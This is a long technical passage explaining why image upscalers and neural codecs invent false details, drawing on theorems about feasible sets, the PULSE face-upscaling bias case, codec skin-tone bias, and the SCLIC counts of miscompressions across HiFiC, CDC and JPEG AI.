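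This bound does not depend on how likely each image is. It would still be D/2 if the chance of an 8 were one in a million. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues call such estimates very pessimistic, so they also prove an average version. It uses the root-mean-square distance between two images drawn independently from those that fit the data, which for the smudge is √0.48·D, or about 0.69D. The best achievable root-mean-square error must lie between half that distance, about 0.35D, and the full distance. Here it is 0.49D, which the weighted average achieves.

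### Why fitting the data is not enough

Running the forward model on the output can expose some invented details. If shrinking the sharp picture does not reproduce the small one, something is wrong. Iagaru and colleagues call a decoder consistent if its outputs always pass this check, to within the noise. If the noise never exceeds ε, the true image's noiseless data lie within ε of the record, and so do those of a consistent output, so the two sets of data differ by at most 2ε. A consistent decoder can therefore invent only details that are almost invisible in the data.

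But those are the details in question. The 6 and the 8 both shrink to the same smudge, so both pass. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a decoder's outputs are realistic and consistent, and it gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same data y, then it must hallucinate details of any size up to half the diameter of the feasible set, for some true image in the set. The decoder's output z is itself a member of the set, so by the argument about distances, some other member x lies at least half the diameter away from z. If x were the true scene, it could have produced the same data, and the decoder would have returned z, including details that x does not have. However, a realistic and consistent decoder cannot invent anything larger than the full diameter. Iagaru and colleagues also give algorithms for estimating the diameter from sample images.

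Iagaru and colleagues prove the same result for stable decoders, whose outputs are realistic and hardly change when noise of the permitted size alters the data. They point out that training on deliberately noisy inputs, a common way to make networks more robust, therefore does not by itself protect against hallucination. The only general remedy they see is to shrink the feasible set by changing the forward problem, for instance by recording more data.

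*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; published in *SIAM Review* in 2025) shows how a particular false detail can get into a particular picture. Let A be a linear forward model, x an image, and x_det a detail that changes the data Ax by at most a small number δ. Suppose that the decoder reconstructs x + x_det to within δ, and that its Lipschitz constant is at most L, meaning that a change in the data changes the output by at most L times as much. If the decoder instead receives the data from x, with noise of up to δ, its input differs from the data for x + x_det by at most 2δ, so its output differs by at most 2Lδ. The output is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of x + x_det. With δ = 0.01 and L = 5, that distance is at most 0.11, so a detail of size 1 appears almost in full in the reconstruction of an image that never had it.

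To demonstrate this, they trained a network to reconstruct brain scans from 20% of the usual MRI measurements. They had added two drawings to one of the training scans, a Mickey Mouse designed to lie in the null space of the scan and a thumb that left a strong trace in the data. When they gave the network measurements of the same brain with neither drawing, it returned a brain with a Mickey Mouse and no thumb. In a similar test with X-ray tomography, which builds a picture of a slice from X-rays taken at many angles, the network added the letters "SIAM" to an image that did not contain them. These examples are contrived, and the transfer was between two versions of the same image, but they isolate the cause well. In the brain test, the network inserted only the drawing that left no evidence in the measurements.

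The network in the theorem need not be unstable, but a decoder that reconstructs both images correctly can be. Suppose the data from a 6 and the data from an 8 differ by 0.01 units, and the decoder reconstructs both digits correctly. A change of 0.01 in its input then changes its output by D, the distance between the two images, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100D. Noise of that size can turn one digit into the other. Gottschling and colleagues call this the accuracy-stability tradeoff, and they prove it for any reconstruction method, including older ones that do not use neural networks.

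Realism has a similar effect on decoders without a random element. Such a decoder can produce 6s and 8s in the right proportions only if tiny differences between smudges determine the digit. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves that the Lipschitz constant of these decoders must grow as their outputs approach the statistics of real images. In its experiments with popular upscaling networks, those with more realistic outputs were also less robust to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input.

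### What the theorems leave open

None of these results gives an error rate for real photographs. The half-diameter theorem guarantees that some image in the feasible set would be reconstructed wrongly, but it doesn't indicate how often such images occur in practice. *The troublesome kernel* proves that if a decoder performs well on two images with nearly identical data, or well on one and badly on the other, random noise triggers a false detail with a probability above zero. The paper's description of hallucinations as "not rare events" is stronger than this result supports. Some noise distributions do make a false detail almost certain, but Gottschling and colleagues construct them for that purpose. The paper also shows that networks without such hallucinations exist for some classes of images, if their builders have enough information about the class. The half-diameter bound still applies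 to these networks, so they can succeed only where no two clearly different images in the class produce nearly the same data. Nobody has shown that licence plates or faces meet this condition at low resolution.

The mathematics is also awkward to apply to decoders that return several answers. For the smudge, a program could show both a 6 and an 8, which many readers would consider the most honest response. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues allow for such programs but score them by the answer farthest from the truth, so the pair has a worst-case error of D, the same as a decoder that always outputs a 6. Iagaru and colleagues use the same score, arguing that in some applications even one hallucinated picture among several is a problem. Their definition of hallucination is more lenient, since it requires every answer to lie close to the false image. A decoder that returns both digits therefore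 does not hallucinate under this definition. Their theorem about consistent decoders does not apply to it either, because its answers are too far apart.

The framework does not cover a decoder that gives no answer, because its definitions require at least one output for every record. It also leaves out the disadvantages of an unhelpful answer. The theorem about consistent decoders does not apply to the blurred average, which is not a realistic image, and a program that marked the character as unreadable would never show a false digit. But neither would show that a 6 was somewhat more likely than an 8 unless it also reported the probabilities.

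## Is it overfitting, or would a perfectly trained network do the same?

People often blame overfitting when a network returns a false digit, but they use the word for at least four different problems, and more training data does not fix all of them. Strictly, overfitting means fitting a model so closely to its training examples that it does worse on new ones, and more data is the usual remedy for that.

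In the earlier example, the smudge is a 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise an 8. A decoder that has to choose one digit will be wrong at least 40% of the time, even if it has learned these probabilities exactly, and no amount of training can lower that minimum.

Faults in training add to that 40%. Suppose 70% of the matching smudges in the training set were 8s. The network would always output an 8 and be wrong 60% of the time. Correcting the proportions would remove 20 percentage points of error and leave the other 40. A training set with no 6s at all would also give 60%, but the developers would then have to find the missing type of image. Memorisation has a smaller effect here. If the network saw this smudge only once in training and repeats whichever digit it saw, it will be wrong 48% of the time on average, and more examples will bring that down to 40%.

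| Cause | What it predicts | Does more data help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised training examples | False details match a particular training image, and results are better on training images than on new ones | Yes, if the images are new and not duplicates |
| Missing types of image | Errors are concentrated on the missing types, which come out as something familiar | Only if it includes those types |
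| Wrong proportions | Errors favour the over-represented type and shift when the mixture changes | Only if it corrects the mixture |
| Lost information | Errors remain with an ideal training set and increase with noise or shrinking | No, the decoder needs a better recording or a larger file |

The causes also interact. Bayes' rule, written as odds, is

p(6 | y) / p(8 | y) = [p(y | 6) / p(y | 8)] × [p(6) / p(8)]

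Faults in the training set matter most where the recorded data are weak. For the smudge, the first factor on the right is 1, so the result depends only on the prior. If the picture were clear enough to be a thousand times more probable given an 8 than given a 6, even a training set with nineteen 6s for every 8 would do little harm. The odds of a 6 against an 8 would be 19 to 1,000, so the decoder would give the 8 a probability of 98%.

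*On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting a decoder's error into a part that affects the measurements and a part that doesn't. The second part lies in the null space, where the prior supplies the content. Calculating the split requires the true image, so it is mainly useful in controlled experiments. It also can't distinguish a bad prior from a good one that happened to give the wrong result for that image.

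### Upscaling digits that the network never saw

Iagaru and colleagues ran an experiment in which the training set lacked some types of image and the network's input had lost information. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. Their forward model blurs a digit and averages it down to 12×12 pixels, so 144 numbers replace 784 and the null space has at least 640 dimensions. They trained an upscaling network called VDSR, with 20 blocks of two layers each, to reverse this, but removed every 1, 3 and 4 from the training images. They still counted these digits as realistic images that the network ought to handle, since real training sets rarely cover everything a network will be given.

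They trained the network three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the small pictures. The level is the typical size of the noise over the whole picture, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Both 0.3 and 0.6 are negligible compared with the brightness of an ordinary digit, but the most similar small pictures in the collection are only about 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of this size can hide the difference between them.

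Iagaru and colleagues then inspected the results for the first 100 test images by eye. The network trained without noise made almost perfect reconstructions and no false digits, even though it had never seen a 1, a 3 or a 4. The network trained with noise at 0.3 produced some false digits, and the one trained with noise at 0.6 produced more, and worse ones. All the outputs from these two networks passed the consistency check.

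In one case, the network trained at 0.6 turned a 4 into a 9. Iagaru and colleagues shrank this false 9, made 50 copies with different noise added, and ran each through the network. Every output was a recognisable 9, so the network reconstructed 9s reliably and had grouped the 4 with them. The small picture of the 4 had no added noise in this test, so the evidence for a 4 was still in the input, but training with noise had made the network insensitive to differences of that size. This is reasonable for a network that will be given noisy pictures, because such a difference usually can't be distinguished from noise.

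Leaving digits out of the training data cannot by itself explain the errors, because the noise-free network was trained without them too. That network could still reconstruct a 4, presumably because its strokes also occur in other digits and because no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same picture. Noise made the shrunken pictures harder to tell apart, so the network had to rely more on its prior, which it had learned from thousands of 9s and no 4s.

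The experiment does not show how many of the errors a complete training set would have prevented, because all three networks were trained without the same digits. Training a network with noise on all ten digits would have shown this. That network would probably still make some mistakes, including turning 9s into 4s, and the half-diameter bound applies to it as well. The test was also small, with one type of network and 100 tiny, centred images, and the researchers who counted the errors found some of them ambiguous. The noise-free result may not carry over to street photographs, which contain far more kinds of object than MNIST does.

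### Obama's face and the dispute over data

A training set can include every type of image but in the wrong proportions. The best-known example involves PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a program for upscaling faces. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. PULSE adjusts those numbers until the face, when shrunk, matches the small input picture. When it enlarges a picture 32 times in each direction, each input pixel corresponds to 1,024 output pixels.

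PULSE was designed to produce a realistic face that matches the low-resolution input when shrunk, rather than to recover one particular person. Menon and colleagues argue that this should be the goal. They show visibly different faces that all shrink to the same picture, so any of them could have been the source.

In June 2020 someone put a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into Face Depixelizer, an online tool that used PULSE, and got back a picture of a white man, as VICE reported in *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. *Image Resolution in Black and White* describes the program's broader tendency to turn some dark faces white. The Verge's *What a Machine Learning Tool That Turns Obama White Can (And Can't)* (2020) called the result a hint of a much bigger problem.

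One explanation was that the training photographs contained too few people of colour. Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, which they had used ready-made. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, agreed that the datasets were biased but argued that the reconstruction method made the bias worse.

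Researchers used cats and dogs to test how the makeup of the training set affects PULSE's errors, which avoids the difficulty of assigning a race to a face that does not exist. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, shrank test pictures by a factor of 64 in each dimension, and had PULSE restore them. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. When the training set was 80% cats, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs. The proportions determined the direction of the errors, but the output was also more lopsided than the training set.

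Jalal and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that dogs make up 80% of the animals, and that even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability of a dog is then at least

0.8 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

so a decoder that always chooses the likelier animal never outputs a cat. This happens even if the world really does contain four dogs for every cat. A decoder can therefore erase a minority without any error in its training data, and a one-sided pattern of mistakes is not enough to prove that the proportions were wrong.

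Their alternative is posterior sampling, which draws an image at random according to its probability given the data, like the decoder that drew a 6 or an 8 by chance. For the most cat-like blur, it would return a cat a third of the time. In theory, as many cats then become dogs as dogs become cats, and this was roughly true in the experiments. But sampling makes more mistakes overall, as it did with the digits. For that blur, it is wrong 44% of the time, against 33% for always answering "dog".

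Equal numbers of errors also do not mean equal risks. If there are four times as many dogs as cats, the same number of errors in each species makes a given cat four times as likely as a given dog to come out wrong. Making the error rates equal would distort the overall mixture. If 10% of each species came out as the other, the share of dogs in the output would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, not 80%. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can achieve both equal error rates and the correct overall mixture when the data cannot fully distinguish a majority group from the others. For people, someone also has to decide which groups to compare. A method with equal rates for White and Asian people generally cannot also have equal rates for White, South Asian and East Asian people.

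Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. The training data biased PULSE towards the majority, and the method increased that bias. But when an image has been shrunk this much, even a generator trained on perfectly representative faces would often return the wrong person.

### Skin tone in neural codecs

Unlike an upscaler, a codec's encoder has the original face, but it can still discard what distinguishes one group of people from another. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained nine neural codecs or variants, including HiFiC and three versions of the diffusion codec CDC, on 64×64-pixel images of faces. They then compressed test faces from a dataset that labels people as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian and records features such as eye shape and skin type (on a six-step scale).

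They trained a separate classifier network to identify each feature from a face, and measured bias as the largest difference in the classifier's accuracy between any two groups. For example, if the accuracy for skin type ranged from 60% in one group to 90% in another, the bias would be 30 points.

Two standard measures of distortion gave almost the same scores for every group, and a third was only slightly worse for African faces. But as the files became smaller, the classifiers' accuracy on skin type fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the others, because the codecs were making dark skin lighter. Accuracy on eye shape fell most for Asian faces. All nine codecs showed this general pattern. The diffusion codecs had the most bias for skin type and HiFiC the least, but for eye shape the order was reversed. Hofer and Böhme caution that differences between types of codec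 are hard to interpret because the codecs also differ in many other ways. Their own dataset includes a face whose skin became darker, so individual errors can go in either direction.

Qiu and colleagues checked the classifier against human judgement. One group of 100 people labelled the skin type in 60 original photographs of African faces, and another 100 labelled it in compressed copies. At about 0.02 bpp, people's ability to identify the original skin type fell by 32%, and they saw the compressed faces as lighter. The classifier's accuracy fell further, partly because of a flaw in the classifier itself. Blurring uncompressed photographs was enough to make it assign a much lighter skin type to more than 30% of African faces, while the equivalent error for the other groups was no more than 6%. The bias scores therefore overstate the codecs' effect, but the human test confirms that much of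 the change was real.

The researchers also varied the training set:

- CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is more than 70% white. It served as the unbalanced case.
- FaceARG has roughly equal numbers from four racial groups. With one of the codecs it reduced the bias at intermediate file sizes, but not below about 0.1 bpp.
- FairFace is balanced across seven groups. It did not reduce the bias, and in some cases increased it, possibly because its faces have more varied poses.
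- With only the African faces from FaceARG, one codec improved and the others changed little.
- With only African faces of the darkest skin type, the codec that had improved reproduced dark skin better still, although the classifier continued to label 30% of the darkest faces as a much lighter type.

An earlier version of the work, Qiu's *Gone with the Bits*, covered five codecs and concluded that a racially balanced training set does not help. The later result is more mixed, and it suggests why balancing by race may be too coarse. In the test dataset, 58% of the African faces have the second-darkest skin type and 39% the darkest. If a training set has a similar mixture, a codec that fits the majority will still make the darkest faces too light. Training only on the darkest faces removes this bias, but the codec would then probably make lighter faces too dark.

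Small files also contribute, since the bias increased as the bitrate fell even with balanced training data. At 0.02 bpp, a face of 64×64 pixels must fit into about 82 bits, or roughly ten letters of plain text. Even then, the codecs could have preserved skin tone, because recording one of six skin types takes fewer than 3 bits. They lost this information because their training rewarded low average distortion and small files, and gave no special weight to skin type. Faces at such low bitrates are an extreme case, so these results cannot show how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

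### When a network copies its training images

Memorisation is the cause that best fits the usual meaning of overfitting. However, a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only copy its training images.

Suppose the training set contains N images x₁ to x_N, and the network receives a noisy picture z in which the noise has standard deviation σ. The output with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of the training images,

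Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

If the training set has only two images, at distances of 1 and 2 from z, the nearer one gets 82% of the weight when σ is 1 and 99.8% when σ is 0.5. As the program removes the noise, the average therefore narrows to a single training image, and the finished picture is a copy of it. An image that appears twice in the training set gets twice the weight, so it is more likely to be copied.

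A diffusion model that fit its training set perfectly would only copy its training images, which is the worst case of overfitting. Diffusion models can produce new pictures only because their networks don't fit the training set that closely. The network may be too small to store every training image, or its developers may stop training after it has learned the general shapes of faces and digits but before it has learned the individual pictures. Adding varied images makes copying harder in both situations. A network could also be called "perfectly trained" if it had learned the true distribution of images. It would copy nothing, but it would still have to guess whether an unclear digit was a 6 or an 8.

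Developers can test for overfitting by training two networks on separate sets of photographs from the same source. If both networks return the same false digit, that digit cannot come from a memorised photograph in either set. If each returns a different detail that matches something in its own set, memorisation is the likely cause.

In the experiment by Gottschling and colleagues, a network added Mickey Mouse to a brain scan through a combination of memorisation and lost information. They describe such methods as overperforming on a single image, meaning that they reconstruct it more accurately than the data allow. They warn that standard training may encourage this, since it rewards accuracy on the training images however the network achieves it.

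Overfitting is deliberate in so-called overfitted codecs, which fit a small network to one picture and store the network's weights as the compressed file. The network is used only for that picture, so it doesn't matter if it fails on others. Because it isn't trained on a collection of photographs, it also can't insert digits or faces learned from other pictures, though it can still lose detail if the file is too small.

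### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

A narrow training set can also make a decoder look better than it is, if the test images resemble the training images. Several research groups have used functional MRI, which records brain activity, to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. In recent methods, one program translates the scan into numbers that describe the picture's appearance and content, and a diffusion model turns those numbers into an image. The results can look very similar to the originals.

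Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two of these methods. Both performed well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which their developers had used to test them. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the pictures in this dataset fall into a limited number of clusters, which the training and test sets share. On a second dataset, designed to avoid such overlap, the outputs still looked realistic but were much less accurate, and simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes or objects. An older, simpler method gave faithful results on both datasets, so the second set of scans did contain usable information.

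They also shuffled the scans so that the brain data had no connection to the pictures. They generated five images from each shuffled scan and kept the one most similar to the original photograph, a selection step that the developers of one method had used. Many of the results were convincing. Selection alone improves the results considerably, because the best of five random attempts is better, on average, than about 83% of such attempts. The rest of the effect comes from the clustered dataset, which makes even a random attempt likely to resemble some of the test pictures.

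Shirakawa and colleagues trace the failure on new pictures partly to what they call output dimension collapse. The translation step often uses linear regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of its training examples. If every training example has a zero in the third position of its description, every prediction will too, whatever the scan contains. When a picture lies outside the range of the examples, the program therefore produces a description of a more familiar kind of picture, and the diffusion model draws that in detail.

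In simulations, adding more clusters to the training set allowed the translation to work for clusters it had never seen. More varied data can fix this kind of failure, but it would not be enough for these brain decoders. Shirakawa and colleagues could not recover the original picture even when they skipped the brain scan and started from the picture's own description, because descriptions based on text leave out too much of what the picture looked like.

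## How often do neural codecs change what an image says?

For the main published count, a dataset called SCLIC (Semantic Changes in Learned Image Compression), Hofer and Böhme had labellers compare 10,828 compressed pictures with their originals. The labellers found at least one detail with a changed meaning in about 60% of the pictures at the stronger of two compression settings, and in about 18% at the weaker one. Hofer and Böhme had picked photographs with plenty of vulnerable detail, such as people and signs, so ordinary photographs would probably show fewer errors. The figures also differ a good deal between codecs, but much of this may come from file size rather than design.

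### How a neural codec works

A neural codec goes through the same stages as JPEG, but trained networks do most of the work:

1. The encoder network turns the picture into a latent representation, a stack of small grids of numbers. These replace JPEG's cosine weights, and training determines what each number describes. JPEG AI, the new standard for neural compression, uses 160 such grids for brightness and 96 for colour.
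2. The codec rounds every number to the nearest integer. JPEG can round more coarsely by using a different table, but most neural codecs have no such table. The encoder's last layer sets the scale of the numbers, and so how much the rounding removes. Developers therefore usually train a separate network for each quality level.
3. An arithmetic coder packs the integers into a file without further loss. It needs a predicted probability for every possible value, and a value with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.
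4. The decoder network turns the integers back into a picture.

Engineers know roughly how often each value occurs among JPEG's cosine weights, but nobody has a formula for this in a learned representation. Almost all neural codecs therefore include a second, smaller pair of networks to predict it, called the hyperprior, which Ballé and colleagues introduced in 2018. The small encoder summarises the latent representation, and the file stores this summary alongside the integers. The small decoder uses the summary to predict how widely the values vary in each part of the picture. In a smooth sky, it might give zero a probability of 90%, so each zero takes only 0.15 bits. An unexpected value with a probability of 0.1% would take 10 bits.

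The arithmetic coder cannot turn a 6 into an 8, because the decoder gets back exactly the integers that were encoded. But the number of bits it needs affects what the encoder learns to keep, since developers train all the networks together on a loss that counts both bits and distortion. A small object in the sky produces unexpected values, which take more bits to store than the sky around it. If storing the object would add more to the loss than leaving it out, training pushes the encoder to leave it out.

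As in the example of the false telephone number, a wrong digit adds little to the distortion. In a 2040×1365-pixel photograph, a wrong digit that changes 300 pixels by 100 brightness levels each, on a scale from 0 to 255, adds 1.1 to the mean squared error. A compressed picture with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB already has a mean squared error of 65, so the digit increases the error by less than 2%.

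### How the decoders differ

Ballé and colleagues' codec, also called hyperprior, comes in two versions. One is trained using squared error alone. When the stored numbers fit several possibilities, its decoder tends towards their average, like the blur in the 6-or-8 example. The other is trained using MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales.

HiFiC keeps the hyperprior and adds the adversarial training described earlier. The trained-network comparison in its distortion term is called LPIPS.

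In CDC, Yang and Mandt's diffusion codec, the stored numbers guide the removal of noise at each step. The starting noise is random, so the same file can produce different pictures. Miscompressions still occurred when Hofer and Böhme changed the starting noise, so the errors were not due only to one particular noise sample.

JPEG AI has neither a discriminator nor a diffusion model. Its developers trained it on squared error and MS-SSIM, using about 5,000 images. The standard offers three decoder networks, which need roughly 8,000, 23,000 and 216,000 multiplications per pixel, so a phone can use one that needs less computation than a server's. The same file can therefore look slightly different on the two devices.

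### JPEG AI as a standard and in phones

The committee that created the JPEG format started the JPEG AI project in January 2019 and later tested 12 competing codecs. ISO (2025) published the core coding system in September, and ISO (2026) added the file format in April. On 26 June, ISO/IEC (2026) published the part that defines the three decoder profiles. The committee says JPEG AI files are about 30% smaller than files made with the best conventional standards at the same visual quality. JPEG AI is intended for uses including cloud storage, surveillance and autonomous vehicles.

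Adoption is at an earlier stage. The committee has demonstrated real-time decoding of 4K images on a Huawei Mate50 Pro phone, but in February 2026 Hofer knew of no user device that had adopted the format. In *JPEG Column*, Pinheiro (2026) reports that in July the committee was still testing the codec's performance on different hardware and had set up a new systematic comparison with other codecs. It was also working to make every device reconstruct exactly the same picture. Processors can give slightly different results for the same floating-point calculation, so the engineers are replacing these calculations with integer arithmetic.

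Speed is unlikely to keep neural codecs out of phones for long. Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, describe a research codec from Apple that encodes a 12-megapixel photograph on an iPhone 17 Pro Max in as little as 230 milliseconds and decodes it in 150. In their user studies, JPEG AI and four conventional codecs needed 2.3 to 3 times as many bits for similar quality. Those comparisons measured how good the pictures looked, not whether small details kept their meaning.

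Like JBIG2, the JPEG AI standard specifies how a decoder reads a file but lets manufacturers design their own encoders. Error rates measured with the committee's reference software may therefore not apply to future phones.

### Three classes of error

Hofer and Böhme inspected 552 decompressed pictures by hand and found miscompressions with all five codecs they tried. They sorted the errors into three classes by how the picture had changed.

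| Class | What changes | Example | Codec and file size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplitude | Brightness, strength of colour or amount of fine detail | A van's lit brake lights go dark | HiFiC, 0.48 bpp |
| Geometry | Position, angle or size | A face in profile, with nose and chin turned in another direction | CDC, 0.24 bpp |
| Shape | Outline | An 8 engraved on a camera lens becomes a 6 | HiFiC, 0.09 bpp |

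Each of these details fits in a 64×64-pixel square, about 0.15% of its picture. Many errors belong to more than one class. Amplitude errors seem to weaken a feature more often than they strengthen it, and in the extreme case the object disappears. In one picture of a Paris park, HiFiC removed all the people on the grass.

The classes do not indicate how serious an error is, so Hofer and Böhme added a separate flag for symbols. It covers letters, numerals, traffic signs, gestures, tattoos, wedding rings and anything else with an agreed meaning in a particular culture. The camera's 8 has the flag, and so does a traffic light that CDC changed from a green arrow to a plain green disc, which would mean drivers may go in any direction. A leaf that came out looking like a crack in the floor does not have the flag and is probably harmless. The flag depends on the viewer, since someone who doesn't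 recognise a religious pendant may not see its absence as important.

Large single objects on plain backgrounds usually survived compression, while small details in busy scenes often did not. Beyond that, Hofer and Böhme saw no clear pattern that would let them predict where errors would occur.

### Counting the errors

SCLIC quantified these observations. Hofer and Böhme selected 1,563 photographs that contained people, writing, vehicles, buildings or similar details from an initial 2,491 in three public collections. They compressed all of these with HiFiC and a draft version of JPEG AI. They also compressed half with the squared-error hyperprior and CDC, and the other half with the MS-SSIM hyperprior and STF, a transformer-based codec trained here on squared error.

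The researchers ran each codec at two settings, chosen to give roughly 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel. For comparison, the JPEG copies in their later viewer study, saved at a common default quality, used between 0.61 and 1.35 bits per pixel.

Three trained student assistants labelled the images over ten months. They switched back and forth between each original and its compressed copy, zoomed in where they wanted, and drew a box around every change that met the criteria of the decision tree described earlier. They drew 18,019 boxes, 84% of them on the lower-bitrate copies.

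| Codec | Decoder and training | Images affected, low setting | Images affected, high setting | Actual average bpp, low / high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperprior | Squared error | 47.4% | 3.2% | 0.27 / 1.08 |
| Hyperprior | MS-SSIM | 53.6% | 15.2% | 0.25 / 0.74 |
| HiFiC | Adversarial | 69.2% | 23.9% | 0.15 / 0.44 |
| STF | Transformer, squared error | 62.8% | 25.7% | 0.26 / 0.52 |
| CDC | Diffusion | 49.4% | 20.1% | 0.25 / 0.63 |
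| JPEG AI draft | Squared error and MS-SSIM | 64.5% | 16.5% | 0.26 / 0.76 |

The averages of 60% and 18% weight each codec by the number of pictures inspected. Hofer and Böhme round these to one picture in two and one in five. Hofer later put the share across both settings at one in three, though it is closer to two in five according to the table.

An affected picture usually had several errors. With HiFiC, the labellers drew an average of 5.4 boxes around errors in each affected picture at the low setting and 2.6 at the high one. The boxes were also smaller in larger files, at about 25 pixels along a side compared with about 43. When the same error affected many similar objects, the labellers marked only three of them, so the number of boxes understates how many objects changed. In one scene, for example, JPEG AI removed every red flag.

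### File size, decoder type and disagreement

Hofer and Böhme conclude that bitrate explains much of the difference in error rates between the codecs. HiFiC, which looks the most dangerous in the table, made the smallest files at both settings, and the squared-error hyperprior, which looks the safest, made the largest. At the high setting, the share of affected pictures falls from 23.9% for HiFiC, at 0.44 bpp, to 3.2% for the squared-error hyperprior, at 1.08 bpp. Across the four codecs in between, the error rate also falls as file size rises, with only slight exceptions.

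The same problem affects a comparison in Hofer's dissertation. Hofer attributes the gap between the two hyperprior versions, 3.2% against 15.2%, to training on a perceptual measure, but the squared-error version used nearly 50% more bits, and the two versions compressed different photographs. At the low setting, where their file sizes were almost equal, the gap was much smaller, 47.4% against 53.6%.

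Comparing the squared-error hyperprior with CDC at the low setting is a fairer test of the decoder, because both compressed the same photographs at almost the same average bitrate. Errors appeared in 47.4% of pictures from the hyperprior, whose decoder has no generative parts, and 49.4% of those from CDC, a diffusion model. STF and JPEG AI also lack adversarial or diffusion decoders, and both had errors in a larger share of pictures than CDC did at a similar bitrate. This is evidence against blaming generative decoders for the whole problem, although decoder type may still affect which errors occur and how convincing they look. Hofer notes that later work by Bergmann and colleagues identified both the training loss and the network architecture as influences.

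A decoder trained on squared error can mislead viewers by leaving an object out. It tends to blur what it cannot determine, and the blur is visible when the choice is between a 6 and an 8, but it can be invisible when the choice is between an object and empty background. Suppose the stored numbers fit a patch of empty sky in 19 cases out of 20, and a patch with a small red wind sock in the other. The average is 95% sky, with a tint of red too faint to notice. JPEG AI removed a red wind sock from one test picture, and a bench and a baby from another.

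Decoders of this kind can also add false details. At 0.19 bpp, the hyperprior model trained to minimise squared error added a patch of colour to the façade of the Burj Khalifa that could be mistaken for paint, and JPEG AI added an antenna to a roof.

The selection of photographs raised the percentages, but it cannot account for most of either figure. The researchers excluded 912 pictures they considered unlikely to contain meaningful small details. Even if none of those would have been affected, including them would have lowered the averages from 60% to about 38% and from 18% to about 12%. The benchmark photographs also had no side longer than 2,304 pixels. A modern phone photograph usually has more pixels, so the same sign or face may cover more of them and survive compression better.

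The labellers often disagreed about what counted as a miscompression. All three independently inspected a sample of 50 pictures. Their agreement on whether a picture contained any miscompression was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When they also had to agree on where it was, alpha was between 0.29 and 0.48. The share of affected pictures in the sample was 24% if all three labellers had to find an error, 48% if two were enough, and 66% if one was enough.

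In the rest of the dataset, only one person inspected each picture and was told to mark a change when in doubt. The percentages are best read as the share of pictures in which a careful person comparing them with the originals finds a change worth reporting. Labellers without specialist knowledge may have missed changes that would matter to a botanist or an engineer.

The JPEG AI figures are also limited to version 0.7 of the draft software. The researchers switched off its optional tools, including its filters, to get the same output each time. They checked that a newer version introduced no different distortions with the same configuration, but they did not count errors with the tools switched on.

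### Below 0.1 bits per pixel

SCLIC's lowest average bitrate was 0.15 bpp, for HiFiC, but some individual pictures used less. A picture with large plain areas needs few bits, even if it contains a small, important detail. The picture of the camera with the altered 8 used 0.09 bpp. HiFiC turned the cross on a church steeple into a star at 0.08 bpp and made a lit smartwatch look switched off at 0.09 bpp.

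Recent codecs compress images much further. *CoD* (2025) presents a diffusion model built for compression that can encode a 512×512-pixel picture in 1,024 bits (0.0039 bpp). That is as much data as 128 letters of plain text, and 1/64 of what the picture would take at 0.25 bpp. An experimental version uses only 64 bits, compared with about 6.3 million for the uncompressed picture. *CoD* reports that shape, colour and general subject survive well at 1,024 bits, and that even the 64-bit version preserves "correct semantics".

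"Semantics" has a much broader meaning here than in Hofer and Böhme's work. A seven-character licence plate, with 36 possible characters in each position, takes just over 36 bits to record exactly. That would leave fewer than 28 of the 64 bits for the car, the street and everyone in it. A decoder can still draw a sharp street scene from so little data, but it has to invent the faces, the small print and the positions of most objects. *CoD* uses FID to evaluate some of its results, a score that compares the statistics of outputs with those of real pictures. A wrong face has little effect on that score if it looks real.

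Relic and colleagues, who built a codec on a pretrained diffusion model, warn that identities and text can differ from the original at very low bitrates (quoted in Hofer and Böhme). *Exploiting Semantic and Pixel Representations for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression* (2026) describes improving both realism and accuracy at these rates as a critical challenge, and proposes a codec that combines two kinds of image description to address it.

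The choice of loss still matters at such low bitrates. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) compared several losses on an existing diffusion codec. As the bitrate fell, squared error led to blur and LPIPS to structured artefacts, while losses based on image-recognition networks kept the content more recognisable. Recognisable content can still be wrong. If a codec turns one dog into another of the same breed, the score on a measure of general content may barely change.

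### What viewers made of the changes

The SCLIC labels reflect the judgement of three trained people. Hofer and Böhme ran the experiment described earlier, with 115 students, to find out whether others saw the same problem. They asked the students to imagine that a photograph they had taken had spread online and that someone else had found it on another platform. Each student judged 12 copies against their originals. Six contained miscompressions, three were JPEGs, two had been through a neural codec without a change in meaning, and one was identical to the original.

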